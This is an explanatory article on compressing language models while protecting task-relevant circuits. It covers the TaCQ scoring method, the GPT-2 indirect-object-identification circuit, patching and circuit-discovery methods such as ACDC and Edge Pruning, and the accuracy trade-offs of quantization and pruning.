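# Protecting chosen circuits while compressing the rest of a model

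## What does it mean to protect a circuit while compressing the rest of a model?

Compression makes a neural network smaller by removing some of its weights or storing them with fewer bits. Protecting a circuit means finding the part of the network that carries out a particular behaviour and leaving it intact while compressing everything else. The idea draws on engineering work to fit language models into less memory and on interpretability research, which tries to explain how a network arrives at its output. *Task-Circuit Quantization* (Xiao, Sung and colleagues, 2025) explicitly links the two. It adapts search methods from interpretability to find a small share of weights that a task depends on, keeps those at 16 bits and cuts the others to two or three bits each.

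Memory is the main reason to compress a model. LLaMA-65B, a 2023 language model with 65 billion weights, needs at least 130 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. *SqueezeLLM* (Kim, Hooper and colleagues, 2023), which gives this figure, also estimates that a model generating text for one user at a time spends most of that time fetching weights from memory, so using fewer bits per weight speeds up generation as well as shrinking the file.

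### Inside a transformer

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) using weights, the numbers it learns in training. It turns each token of the text into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to every vector. The running sum is called the residual stream, and all components read from it and add their output to it.

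Each layer contains attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) neurons. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes how strongly to draw on, or "attend to", each earlier position, and copies information from the positions it attends to. MLP neurons work at one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the vector there, applies a non-linear function and writes the result back. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, has 144 attention heads, with 12 in each of its 12 layers.

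### Pruning, quantization and one row of weights

Pruning sets weights to zero. Unstructured pruning zeroes individual weights anywhere in the model, while structured pruning removes whole heads or neurons. Sparsity is the share of weights removed. Quantization keeps every weight but stores it at lower precision. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) uses this difference to distinguish the two families of methods.

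With N bits a computer can distinguish 2^N values, so the weights in a row have to share a grid of that many values. If the grid is evenly spaced, the distance between neighbouring values is

step = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2^N − 1)

and every weight moves to the nearest value on the grid.

Suppose a row of four weights, −1.0, −0.3, 0.2 and 2.0, is quantized to two bits per weight. The range is 3.0, so the step is 3.0 / 3 = 1 and the grid is −1, 0, 1, 2. Rounding each weight to the nearest grid value gives −1, 0, 0, 2. Both middle weights become zero, and the largest error is 0.3.

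Now store 2.0 separately at full precision and build a grid for the other three. Their range is 1.2, the step is 0.4, and the grid runs −1.0, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2. Only −0.3 has to move, to −0.2, so the largest error falls to 0.1. (This grid starts at the smallest weight. Xiao and colleagues' formula shifts the grid so that zero lies on it, which would make the largest error 0.2.)

Holding out 2.0 helped only the other weights in its row. The first grid already stored 2.0 exactly, but including such a large weight stretched the grid for the whole row. If −0.3 is held out instead, the range stays at 3.0 and 0.2 still rounds to zero. This makes later experiments harder to interpret, because when holding out a few weights improves a model, those weights may have carried the behaviour or may simply have been large.

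Real models have many such rows. In LLaMA-7B, Kim and colleagues found about 99.9% of the weights within roughly a tenth of the full range, so removing the other 0.1% could shrink the range tenfold. In *SpQR*, Dettmers, Svirschevski and colleagues (2023) found that 1% of the weights accounted for over 75% of the total quantization error in some cases. Their method keeps about 1% of the weights at 16 bits and computes the grids for the rest without them. Xiao and colleagues, unlike these two groups, were looking for a circuit. They ranked weights by a saliency score, which estimates how much a task depends on each weight.

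### A circuit in GPT-2

They use "circuit" to mean a set of weights that scores high on a task. Interpretability researchers usually mean something more structured. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) treats the model as a graph, with heads, neurons and other components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A circuit is then a part of that graph responsible for some behaviour.

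In indirect object identification (IOI), a model given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". It can do this by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues traced this procedure in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

| Class of head | Number | Role in the example sentence |
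|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition by way of "went" |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | At the last word, use that signal to turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise her logit |
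| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Attend to names in the same way, but lower their logits |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Take over the copying of "Mary" when the Name Movers are out of action |

The "S" stands for the subject, John. It is unclear why a model would contain heads that work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads hedge against confident mistakes.

The researchers found the backup heads by accident. To check that they had missed nothing, they knocked out all three Name Movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the model's preference for "Mary" fell by only 5%. The outputs of other heads had changed, and the researchers named the eight with the largest effect the Backup Name Movers.

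The circuit explains the behaviour well but not completely. The 26 heads still produced 87% of the full model's preference for the right name when every other head was knocked out. But when Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, some sets produced a difference nearly as large as the original preference. The study also left the MLPs in place throughout. Knocking out any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of them together destroyed the behaviour. Protecting the 26 heads while compressing the MLPs therefore means compressing components that the heads need.

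Protecting the circuit also means protecting a sizable share of the model's attention heads, 26 of 144, or 18%. Wang and colleagues put the circuit at only 1.1% of the model's pairs of head and token position, since most heads matter at only one or two positions in the sentence. But a head uses the same weights at every position, so protecting what it does at one position means protecting the whole head.

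### Logit difference, patching and attribution

To say how much of a behaviour survives, one needs a number for it. For IOI the usual choice is the logit difference:

logit difference = logit of "Mary" − logit of "John"

A logit difference of zero means the model gives the two names equal probability, and a negative difference means it gives the wrong name a higher probability. Because probabilities depend exponentially on logits, a difference of d makes "Mary" e^d times as probable as "John". Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, averaged over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to a ratio of about 35 to 1. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences.

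Activation patching measures a component's causal effect on the logit difference. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. For the example sentence, the experimenter first runs the model on a second sentence that calls for the other answer, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and saves the output of the heads under study. The experimenter then runs the model on the original sentence, replaces those heads' output with the saved version, lets the later layers compute as usual, and measures the logit difference. When Wang and colleagues did this with the S-Inhibition heads, the mean logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary".

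One can also patch in the opposite direction, from the original sentence into the altered one. Patching altered activations into the original run tests whether the model needs a component to maintain the behaviour, while the reverse tests whether the component is enough to restore it. The results can differ when either of two heads is sufficient, because disturbing one changes little as long as the other still works, yet restoring either one brings the behaviour back. Patching also traces only what differs between the two sentences. Both sentences here require a name next, so patching misses a component that only detects this, even though the behaviour depends on it, because the component does the same thing in both runs.

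Direct logit attribution involves no intervention. The final vector is a sum of everything the components wrote, and apart from a normalization step the conversion to logits is linear, so the logit difference splits into one contribution per component:

contribution of head i = (output of head i) · (direction for "Mary" − direction for "John")

The dot is an inner product, and the directions are the vectors the model uses to compute each name's logit. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) hold the normalization at its value in the undamaged run so they can compare contributions before and after compression.

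Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, computed these contributions for unpruned GPT-2 on 300 sentences of their own. The Name Movers contributed +3.58 logits and the Negative Name Movers −2.09. The S-Inhibition heads contributed only +0.38, and the three classes that detect the repeated name contributed almost nothing. Yet swapping the S-Inhibition heads' outputs is enough to reverse the answer. These heads work by changing where the Name Movers attend, so direct attribution counts their effect as part of the Name Movers' contribution. A protected set chosen by direct attribution alone would therefore leave out heads that the behaviour needs.

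### Four kinds of protection

Papers on compression use "protect" and "preserve" for several different treatments.

The first kind of protection is exemption from pruning. Faumi and Sumanathilaka prune a head by zeroing its slices of the weight matrices, so exempting a head means leaving its slices unchanged. If the overall pruning target stays fixed, a larger share of the other heads must be removed. For example, pruning half of GPT-2's 144 heads means removing 72. If the 26 IOI heads are exempt, those 72 must come from the remaining 118, which is 61% of them. An exempt head may still lose precision if it is quantized with the rest of the model.

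Quantization methods more often protect the chosen weights by storing them at 16 bits each and the rest at two, three or four. Both SpQR and Task-Circuit Quantization do this. A weight stored at 16 bits can still change unless it is also frozen, which is a separate decision.

The difference comes from error compensation. GPTQ, a quantization method that many others build on, rounds a weight matrix one column at a time. After each column, it adjusts the columns not yet rounded to keep the layer's output on a small set of example texts, the calibration data, as close as possible to the original. Suppose the four weights in the row above always receive equal inputs. The output then depends only on their sum, which is 0.9. Holding out 2.0 and rounding −0.3 to −0.2 raises the sum to 1.0. Changing the held-out weight from 2.0 to 1.9 restores the original output, but the weight then no longer has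 its original value, even though it is still stored in 16 bits.

SpQR, by Dettmers and colleagues, adjusts the 16-bit weights to compensate for leftover rounding error. Xiao and colleagues instead freeze the protected weights by setting them to zero before GPTQ runs and restoring their original values afterwards. Adjusting the protected weights helps preserve the layer's output on the calibration texts. Freezing them keeps the weights that the search identified, but then the most precisely stored weights in the matrix can't absorb error. It is hard to say in general which is better for a circuit, because compressing the rest of the model changes the inputs to the frozen weights anyway.

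The coarsest protection gives whole layers more bits. Every weight in such a layer is still rounded, but on a finer grid. At four bits, the example row has a step of 3.0 / 15 = 0.2 and a largest error of 0.1, the same as when 2.0 is held out and the other weights are stored at two bits. The two methods differ greatly in storage for a row of realistic length. A row of 4,096 weights takes 8,192 bits at two bits each. Holding out one weight, with 32 bits for its value and location, raises the total to 8,222 bits, while moving the whole row to four bits raises it to 16,384. An intermediate scheme, SliM-LLM, gives groups of weights one bit more or one bit less than the target, according to Xiao and colleagues.

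### Three kinds of loss

Protection of any kind can still leave three things worse off.

Compression may degrade the protected behaviour itself. In IOI, this would appear as a lower logit difference. It can happen even when all 26 heads are intact, because they read from a residual stream that compressed components also write to.

Off-target loss is damage to behaviours that the protected set was not chosen for. For example, GPT-2 can complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that the largest direct contributions to this behaviour come from MLPs in layers 8 to 10. Protecting only the 26 IOI heads leaves those MLPs unprotected, and a test on sentences about Mary and John would not reveal any resulting damage.

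Finally, protecting weights gives up some of the memory or speed gained by compression. Xiao and colleagues calculate the average bits per weight as N − Nr + 32r, where N is the number of bits used for each unprotected weight and r is the protected share. Protecting 0.35% of the weights in a two-bit model brings the average to about 2.1 bits. This adds little memory, but scattered 16-bit weights need their own multiplication routine, which can slow the model down. *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral* (2025) reports that, in tests on two small Llama models, a scheme of this type ran 1.2 to 1.4 times slower than other software for running quantized models.

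## How are the weights or components to protect chosen?

Researchers first protected small numbers of weights to preserve a model's general quality rather than a particular behaviour. In 2022 Tim Dettmers and colleagues released LLM.int8(), which stores most of a model at 8 bits and keeps a small share of outliers at 16. SpQR and SqueezeLLM, both from 2023, keep individual weights at higher precision. SpQR chooses them by how much error rounding each weight causes in its own layer's output, while SqueezeLLM chooses them by how strongly the whole model's loss responds to each weight. AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization), also from 2023, stores all weights at the same precision but rescales the important ones before rounding to reduce their rounding error.

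*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu et al., 2024) reports that deleting a single weight can ruin a model's ability to produce text. Anyone compressing a model should protect such a weight, but finding it doesn't show where in the model a particular behaviour happens, because every behaviour depends on it.

For Task-Circuit Quantization (TaCQ), Xiao and colleagues score weights for a chosen task. Their score accounts for both how far rounding will move each weight and effects beyond a single layer. They argue that earlier scores leave out one or the other, and so fail to predict how much quantization will change the model's final loss.

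### The TaCQ score, step by step

The loss is a number that rises as the model gives lower probability to the correct next tokens in the calibration data, which for TaCQ usually comes from the task itself. For each weight w, one backward pass through the model yields a gradient g, the rate at which the loss changes as w moves. If quantization moves w to Q(w), the new loss is approximately

L(Q(w)) ≈ L(w) + g · (Q(w) − w)

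This first-order estimate treats the loss as a straight line near w. If the gradient is 0.2 and w changes by 0.01, the estimated change in loss is 0.002.

Nobody knows Q(w) until quantization has run, so Xiao and colleagues quantize the whole model once without protecting anything and record where each weight lands. Holding out some weights later shifts the result slightly, but they usually hold out only about 0.35% of them and treat the trial values as close enough. Dropping the signs gives a score they call quantization-aware localization (QAL):

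QAL = |g| × |Q(w) − w|

A weight that happens to lie near a grid value gets a QAL near zero, however much the model depends on it. That would be right if the trial values were exact. They aren't, and GPTQ also adjusts weights as it goes, so a weight that hardly moved in the trial may move further in the final run. To compensate, Xiao and colleagues add a measure that ignores rounding, the magnitude-sharpened gradient (MSG):

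MSG = |w| × |g|

MSG comes from the same first-order estimate with zero in place of Q(w), so it approximates the effect of deleting the weight. Before TaCQ, the 2018 pruning method SNIP used the same product of weight and gradient to rank a new network's connections before training and decide which to remove.

The full score combines the two:

TaCQ = |w| × |g| × |Q(w) − w|

Multiplying MSG by QAL would include the gradient twice. Xiao and colleagues include it only once because squaring it rarely mattered in their experiments, and because most gradients are far below 1, so their squares are too small for a computer to handle easily.

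Suppose there is room to protect only one of three weights:

| Weight | Value of w | Gradient | Rounding change | MSG | QAL | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.01 | **0.100** | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.020 | **0.040** | 0.004 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.020 | **0.008** |

A is large and influential, but it is already very close to a value on the quantization grid. Quantization changes B a lot, but B is small. C has the highest product of MSG and QAL, although it doesn't have the highest value of either.

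Taken literally, the first-order estimate favours B, because rounding B changes the loss by 0.04 and rounding C by only 0.02. The product does not estimate the loss change, or any other quantity. It is a ranking rule that favours weights with reasonably high values on both measures, so the case for it has to come from experiments. (With the gradient squared, B and C would tie at 0.0008.)

### The debt to edge attribution patching

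TaCQ's QAL term adapts a formula from interpretability. Activation patching, described above, needs a separate run of the model for every component or connection under test. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced those runs with an estimate. They run the model on the original sentence and on an altered one, then score each edge:

attribution score = (altered activation − original activation) · gradient

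Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores all edges at once using two forward passes and one backward pass. It keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores as the circuit.

In TaCQ, Xiao and colleagues compare a model's weights with their quantized versions, instead of comparing its activations on a sentence and an altered version of it. A high score therefore means something different. In an IOI experiment, the two sentences differ only in which name the model should output, so an edge scores high if it carries information about the names. TaCQ uses the same input throughout, so a weight scores high if rounding it would affect the loss on the task's texts for any reason, even if the weight only helps the model produce grammatical English.

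Syed and colleagues compared their estimates with real activation patching in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice the true effects. When they moved one activation gradually from its original value to its altered one, the effect on the output levelled off, so a straight line drawn from the starting point overshot. TaCQ may have similar errors, because rounding to two bits also moves many weights a long way. Still, on two of the three tasks tested, EAP matched earlier hand-made circuits better than a slower method based on real patching did, so a ranking can apparently be useful even when the estimates behind it are poor.

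### What each factor adds

Xiao and colleagues tested the factors separately on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion weights. They changed only the score used to choose the protected weights and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gets about 25% of answers right.

| Score | Formula | Accuracy at 2 bits (%) | Accuracy at 3 bits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
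| Magnitude | \|w\| | 32.98 | 59.79 |
| Signed gradient | g, summed over examples | 34.23 | 61.74 |
| Fisher | g² | 41.80 | 62.20 |
| Absolute gradient | \|g\| | 42.70 | 62.09 |
| QAL | \|g\| × \|Q(w) − w\| | 47.75 | 63.22 |
| MSG | \|w\| × \|g\| | 47.86 | 63.25 |
| TaCQ | \|w\| × \|g\| × \|Q(w) − w\| | 49.19 | 63.90 |

The unquantized model scores 66.51%, and two-bit GPTQ with no protected weights scores 26.76%. Protecting weights by magnitude, which uses no information about the task, gains about six points over unprotected GPTQ. This may be because holding out a large weight gives its neighbours a finer quantization grid, as in the four-weight row in the previous section.

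Gradients do much better, provided their absolute values are taken before averaging across examples. Otherwise, a weight whose increase raises the loss on one example and lowers it on another can have a total gradient near zero even though both examples depend on it. Taking absolute values first adds more than eight points at two bits.

Multiplying the absolute gradient by either the weight or the rounding change adds another five. The two work equally well, which is odd because MSG contains no information about quantization. Part of MSG's success may again come from removing large weights from the grid.

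The evidence for using all three factors is weaker. At two bits, the full score beats MSG by 1.3 points. The ablation has no error bars, but in the main results TaCQ's accuracy at two bits varied by only 0.37 points over three samples of calibration data, so this gain is probably real. At three bits, TaCQ's accuracy is 63.90% in the ablation but 63.28% (± 0.41) in the main results, and the lower figure is no better than MSG alone.

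### Subtracting general importance

All these scores rate a weight highly if the chosen task depends on it, even if everything else depends on it too. One remedy is to compute importance twice, on the wanted behaviour and on ordinary text, and subtract. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, do this for safety:

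SafeScore = I_safe − β × I_gen

Here I is the squared gradient of the loss, averaged over examples. It approximates the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a small change in each weight. The number β sets how heavily a weight's general importance counts against it.

They use AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, for I_safe and Databricks Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, for I_gen. Each example in both is a single request and reply, so the subtraction should mostly remove what any such exchange needs and leave what is particular to harmful requests. How well this works depends on how closely the datasets match. If one had long replies and the other short ones, the score would partly reflect reply length.

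The fairness version needs a different loss, because no single continuation counts as the fair one. Al Hakim and colleagues take pairs of sentences from StereoSet, one completing a context with a stereotype and the other with its opposite:

fairness loss = |loss on the stereotyped completion − loss on the opposite one|

The loss is zero when the model assigns both the same probability. They subtract general importance measured on English Wikipedia and add the fairness and safety scores. They then keep the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and quantize the rest to 4 bits.

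The choice of β can decide which weight gets 16 bits. For example, weight P might have I_safe = 10 and I_gen = 12, while weight Q has I_safe = 4 and I_gen = 1. Without subtraction, P ranks first. With β = 1, the scores (I_safe − β·I_gen) are −2 for P and 3 for Q, so Q ranks first. With β = 0.5, the scores are 4 and 3.5, so P ranks first again.

Q is not obviously the better choice. By this measure, safety depends on P more than twice as much as on Q, and rounding P would damage both safety and general ability. The approach comes from work on medical image classifiers that aimed to narrow a performance gap between demographic groups. Al Hakim and colleagues treat general ability as the group already doing well. This makes most sense if general ability will survive quantization anyway, for instance because the quantizer is calibrated on general text. If it won't, a strict subtraction could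 leave unprotected the weights that both general ability and refusing harmful requests rely on. The ablation above raises another doubt, since I contains neither the size of the weight nor the rounding change, and each of those improved TaCQ's choices on MMLU.

Subtraction is easier to justify when the goal is to delete a behaviour, because overlap with general ability is then a reason to leave a weight alone. In *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) subtracted each neuron's importance for toxic text from its general importance, and pruned the neurons with the lowest results. Removing 100 neurons, about 0.3% of those in the targeted layers, made a small model's replies less toxic without making it worse at predicting ordinary text. But they plotted the change in toxicity for the same 93 prompts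 they had used to choose the neurons, so the effect on new prompts may be smaller.

### Relevance propagation

Hatefi and colleagues did not use squared gradients. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a 2015 method whose original purpose was to find out which pixels led an image classifier to its answer. LRP starts with the model's output score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, and so on down to the input. If unit i in one layer feeds unit j in the next, its share is

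relevance passed from j to i = (z_ij / z_j) × relevance of j

where z_ij is the activation of i times the weight connecting it to j, and z_j is the sum of all such contributions to j. If j has relevance 2 and receives contributions of 3 and 1, the two units below get 1.5 and 0.5. The total stays the same from layer to layer, a property that *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) presents as the method's basic principle and uses to score attention heads.

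LRP looks quite unlike a gradient method, but the two are close relatives. In a simple network of linear layers and ReLUs (units that replace negative values with zero), with no added constants, the relevance passing through a weight works out to

relevance of w = w × (gradient of the output with respect to w)

This differs from MSG only in its sign and in using the output instead of the loss. In transformers the two differ further, because attention and normalization need their own propagation rules.

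The same relevance scores can serve compression or circuit-finding, depending on which examples are used to compute them. *Pruning by Explaining* (2019) proposed these scores as a criterion for pruning image classifiers. *Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning* (2022) used another attribution score to rank the neurons in each layer of a language model by their contribution to one task, then pruned the lowest-ranked. Hatefi and colleagues tried one method for both compression and circuit-finding.

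For general compression, they scored weights on 128 passages of web text and pruned half the weights in every row. LRP did about as well as Wanda, a simpler method that uses only the size of each weight and the activations it receives. In Llama-3-8B, perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, rose from 6.13 to 9.82 with LRP and 9.86 with Wanda. Pruning the smallest weights instead raised it to 206.82. Wanda had a slightly higher mean accuracy on a set of standard tasks, 57.07% against 55.18% for LRP.

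To find a circuit, they switched to IOI sentences and a much smaller model, OPT-125M. They removed more and more weights or components, starting with the lowest-scoring, and tracked accuracy on the task. Accuracy stays flat while the removed parts are unnecessary for the task and drops sharply once something essential is removed. Here LRP preserved the behaviour with fewer remaining weights than Wanda, and both beat plain gradients and activations. Wanda never uses the model's output, so it can identify weights that are active on IOI sentences but not which of them lead to the right name.

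### Is a high-scoring set a circuit?

Xiao and colleagues define a circuit loosely enough that the top-scoring weights count as one. The stricter definition requires testing whether the set can produce the behaviour without any contribution from the rest of the network, as Wang and colleagues did for the 26 attention heads in GPT-2's indirect object identification (IOI) circuit.

TaCQ's experiments do not include such a test. About 99.65% of the weights remain in the model at two or three bits and still do most of the computation. Higher accuracy shows that the chosen weights were good ones to store precisely, but the task may also depend on all the others. Some of the chosen weights probably help with text prediction in general rather than only with the task, because TaCQ still outperformed the strongest competing method on the exam when Xiao and colleagues scored weights on Wikipedia articles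 instead of exam questions.

Scoring weights one at a time can also miss what they do together. Suppose a unit adds two inputs and caps the result at 1, and each input is 1. The sum is 2, so a small change to either input has no effect on the output. Both gradients are therefore zero, and any score that multiplies by the gradient ranks the weights that produce these inputs last. Yet removing both inputs lowers the output from 1 to 0. TaCQ's estimate assumes that only one weight changes, but quantization changes nearly all of them at once.

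Hatefi and colleagues come closer to a real test because they set the low-scoring weights to zero and check that the model can still do the task. This shows that the remaining weights are enough for the behaviour, at least among the parts they pruned. Their main result for individual weights covers only MLP weights. Wang and colleagues instead tested attention heads and left the MLPs in place.

### Testing connections causally

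Other methods build the test into the search. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit Discovery. ACDC starts with the full graph of components and works backwards from the output, testing each component's incoming edges one at a time. It replaces the value an edge carries with the value from an altered sentence, then measures how far the model's predictions are from those of the full model. If the replacement increases this difference by less than a threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. Otherwise, it restores the edge.

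ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges for the task of giving a war an end year later than its start year. Researchers had already identified all 68 by hand.

ACDC tests each edge in a graph that has already lost many others, so it detects some effects of removing edges in combination. However, it never reverses a decision, and in one case Conmy and colleagues found that the order of testing changed the result. Small losses can also accumulate. With a threshold of 0.0001, removing 30,000 edges could produce a total difference of 3, which is very large on the scale used below.

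Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, search for all the edges together. They give every edge a number z between 0 and 1, and let the component at its end read a mixture:

input from the edge = z × original activation + (1 − z) × altered activation

Training then adjusts all the z values at once, leaving the model's weights fixed. The aim is to keep the predictions close to the full model's while pushing as many z values as possible towards zero. At the end, each z is rounded to 0 or 1, and the edges whose z is 1 form the circuit.

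They compared this method, Edge Pruning, with ACDC and EAP on IOI. They had each method remove 96.6% of GPT-2 small's edges, using 200 example sentences and one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. The table shows how far each circuit's predictions on new sentences differed from the full model's, measured by KL divergence, where 0 means the predictions are identical. Choosing at random between the two names would give 0.69.

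| Method | How it chooses edges | KL divergence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Estimates each edge's effect from gradients | 3.47 | 21 seconds |
| ACDC | Removes edges in turn and measures the effect | 0.92 | 5.2 hours |
| Edge Pruning | Trains a mask over all edges together | 0.25 | 46 minutes |

EAP's result matters most for TaCQ, because the two rely on the same kind of estimate. The edges with the highest individual scores did not reproduce the behaviour without the other edges. Syed and colleagues had rated EAP above ACDC, but they measured overlap with circuits found by hand, which they acknowledge are imperfect. Reproducing the behaviour is the more relevant standard for deciding what to protect.

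These results show that a high-scoring set of weights needs testing before anyone calls it a circuit in the stricter sense. They don't show that TaCQ chooses badly, because the removed edges in these tests carry information from a different sentence, which is much harsher than rounding. A set of weights could fail this test and still be the best one to give a few extra bits.

### The cost on large models

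ACDC's running time grows with the number of edges. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) found that ACDC often takes hours to find one circuit, even with a coarse graph. CodeLlama-13B, a programming model with 13 billion weights, has about 3.9 million edges. At the speed in the table, ACDC would need about 26 days to test them all, even if each run took no longer than a run of GPT-2 small, which is over 100 times smaller.

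Edge Pruning can handle a model with 13 billion weights, but it needs a lot of compute. Bhaskar and colleagues used it to find how CodeLlama-13B evaluates expressions such as "(True and False) or True". With worked examples in the prompt, a circuit of 1,464 edges answered 87.25% correctly, against 89.25% for the full model. With only an instruction, a circuit of 1,041 edges answered 79.25% correctly, against 82% for the full model. Each search took about 35 hours on 32 H100s, or about 1,120 GPU-hours, and covered one narrow task and one style of prompt. By comparison, TaCQ needs a trial quantization and one backward pass per calibration example, and Xiao and colleagues have run it on a model with 32 billion weights.

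Combining the approaches saves some time. Syed and colleagues suggested using EAP to discard most edges and ACDC to examine the rest. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* instead follows EAP with Edge Pruning, and reports a 46% reduction in time with no loss of faithfulness to the full model. But an edge that EAP wrongly discards never reaches the more careful second stage.

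Even a well-tested circuit of edges doesn't specify which weights to protect, because an edge connects two components and the weights belong to the components. The 1,041 edges in CodeLlama's circuit are only 0.03% of the total, but the components they connect could contain a far larger share of the weights. Anyone compressing the model would have to protect whole components or rank the weights inside them.

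Methods that test components directly avoid part of this problem. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* trains masks over units ranging from whole blocks down to single neurons, so its result corresponds to particular weights. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning in Large Language Models* masks each attention head on a small set of reasoning problems, estimates how much performance falls, and converts the result into importance values for the weights in that head's matrices. A model has far fewer heads than edges (144 against 32,000 in GPT-2 small), so causal testing of heads takes much less compute. But masking a single head can still underestimate its importance if another head compensates for it.

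## How much does protection save on the chosen task, and what do other tasks lose?

Protection can only preserve performance that compression would otherwise lose, and that loss varies a lot between tasks. Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) measured it in *UNICOMP* by compressing Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, two chat models of similar size, without protecting anything in particular. They ran the compressed models through a wide set of tests and expressed each score as a percentage of the original model's. The table shows the percentages for Llama. SparseGPT is a pruning method that adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones.

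| Compression | Knowledge | Languages and social bias | Reasoning | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits, AWQ | 99.8 | 96.5 | 87.4 | 100.0 |
| 4 bits, GPTQ | 99.9 | 90.1 | 81.2 | 89.4 |
| Half the weights pruned, SparseGPT | 85.5 | 73.5 | 47.5 | 88.3 |
| Half the weights pruned, Wanda | 83.7 | 68.2 | 40.2 | 73.0 |

At four bits, scores on the knowledge tests barely change, but accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, drops from 30.2% to 22.0% with AWQ and 19.8% with GPTQ. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that small errors build up over a long chain of reasoning. Qwen lost less in most of these comparisons. With half its weights pruned using Wanda, it kept 79% of its reasoning score, about twice the share Llama kept.

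The percentages of accuracy retained understate the damage because they include correct guesses. Pruning with Wanda cut Llama's MMLU accuracy from 61.4% to 40.6%, so the model retained 66% of its accuracy, but only 43% of its margin above the 25% expected from guessing. On GPQA-Diamond, a hard science exam with four options per question, the pruned model scored 23.3%, which is no better than guessing but counts as 70% retained. Even allowing for guessing, reasoning lost more than knowledge. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems where the model has to write out a number, accuracy dropped from 76.8% to 19.5%.

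Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) appear to contradict this in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, where they conclude that pruning harms knowledge more than reasoning. Their knowledge test, MuSiQue, consists of questions that require several facts, which the model has to recall to write an answer without being given options. They pruned 40% of the weights of a 70-billion-weight Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. The share of exactly correct MuSiQue answers fell from 13% to 6%, while accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell only from 63.3% to 56.7%. The two findings are compatible if pruned models can still recognise facts they can no longer recall. In that case, a multiple-choice score is a poor guide to how well a compressed model will write answers.

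### What 0.35% of the weights can save

The most detailed results on protecting weights for a chosen task come from TaCQ, which ranks weights by their size, their gradient and how much rounding is expected to change them. Xiao and colleagues tested it mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, keeping about 0.35% of the weights at 16 bits. They used GSM8K, MMLU and Spider, in which the model turns a question about a database into an SQL query. For each task they took about 262,000 tokens of examples (318 examples for GSM8K, 1,520 for Spider) and tested the compressed model on other questions. They gave the competing methods the same examples and slightly more memory.

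SliM-LLM, which varies the number of bits by group, was the strongest competitor. "Unprotected" in this table means GPTQ with no weights held out. All figures are accuracy in per cent.

| | GSM8K | Spider | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 73.5 | 67.6 | 66.5 |
| 2 bits, unprotected | 2.9 | 0.2 | 26.8 |
| 2 bits, SliM-LLM | 20.1 | 0.0 | 34.8 |
| 2 bits, TaCQ | 36.1 | 21.9 | 49.2 |
| 3 bits, unprotected | 52.0 | 36.7 | 56.3 |
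| 3 bits, SliM-LLM | 66.2 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| 3 bits, TaCQ | 67.1 | 60.4 | 63.3 |

At two bits, protecting these few weights takes the model from useless to partly working. On Spider, all of the protected model's outputs looked like SQL, though some were wrong. The other methods mostly produced text that didn't resemble a query.

The compressed model is still badly damaged. It has lost half of its accuracy on GSM8K and two thirds on Spider, where it falls from 68% to 22%, so anyone who needs correct SQL would be better off with the original. It keeps 74% of the original MMLU score, but only 58% of the margin over guessing.

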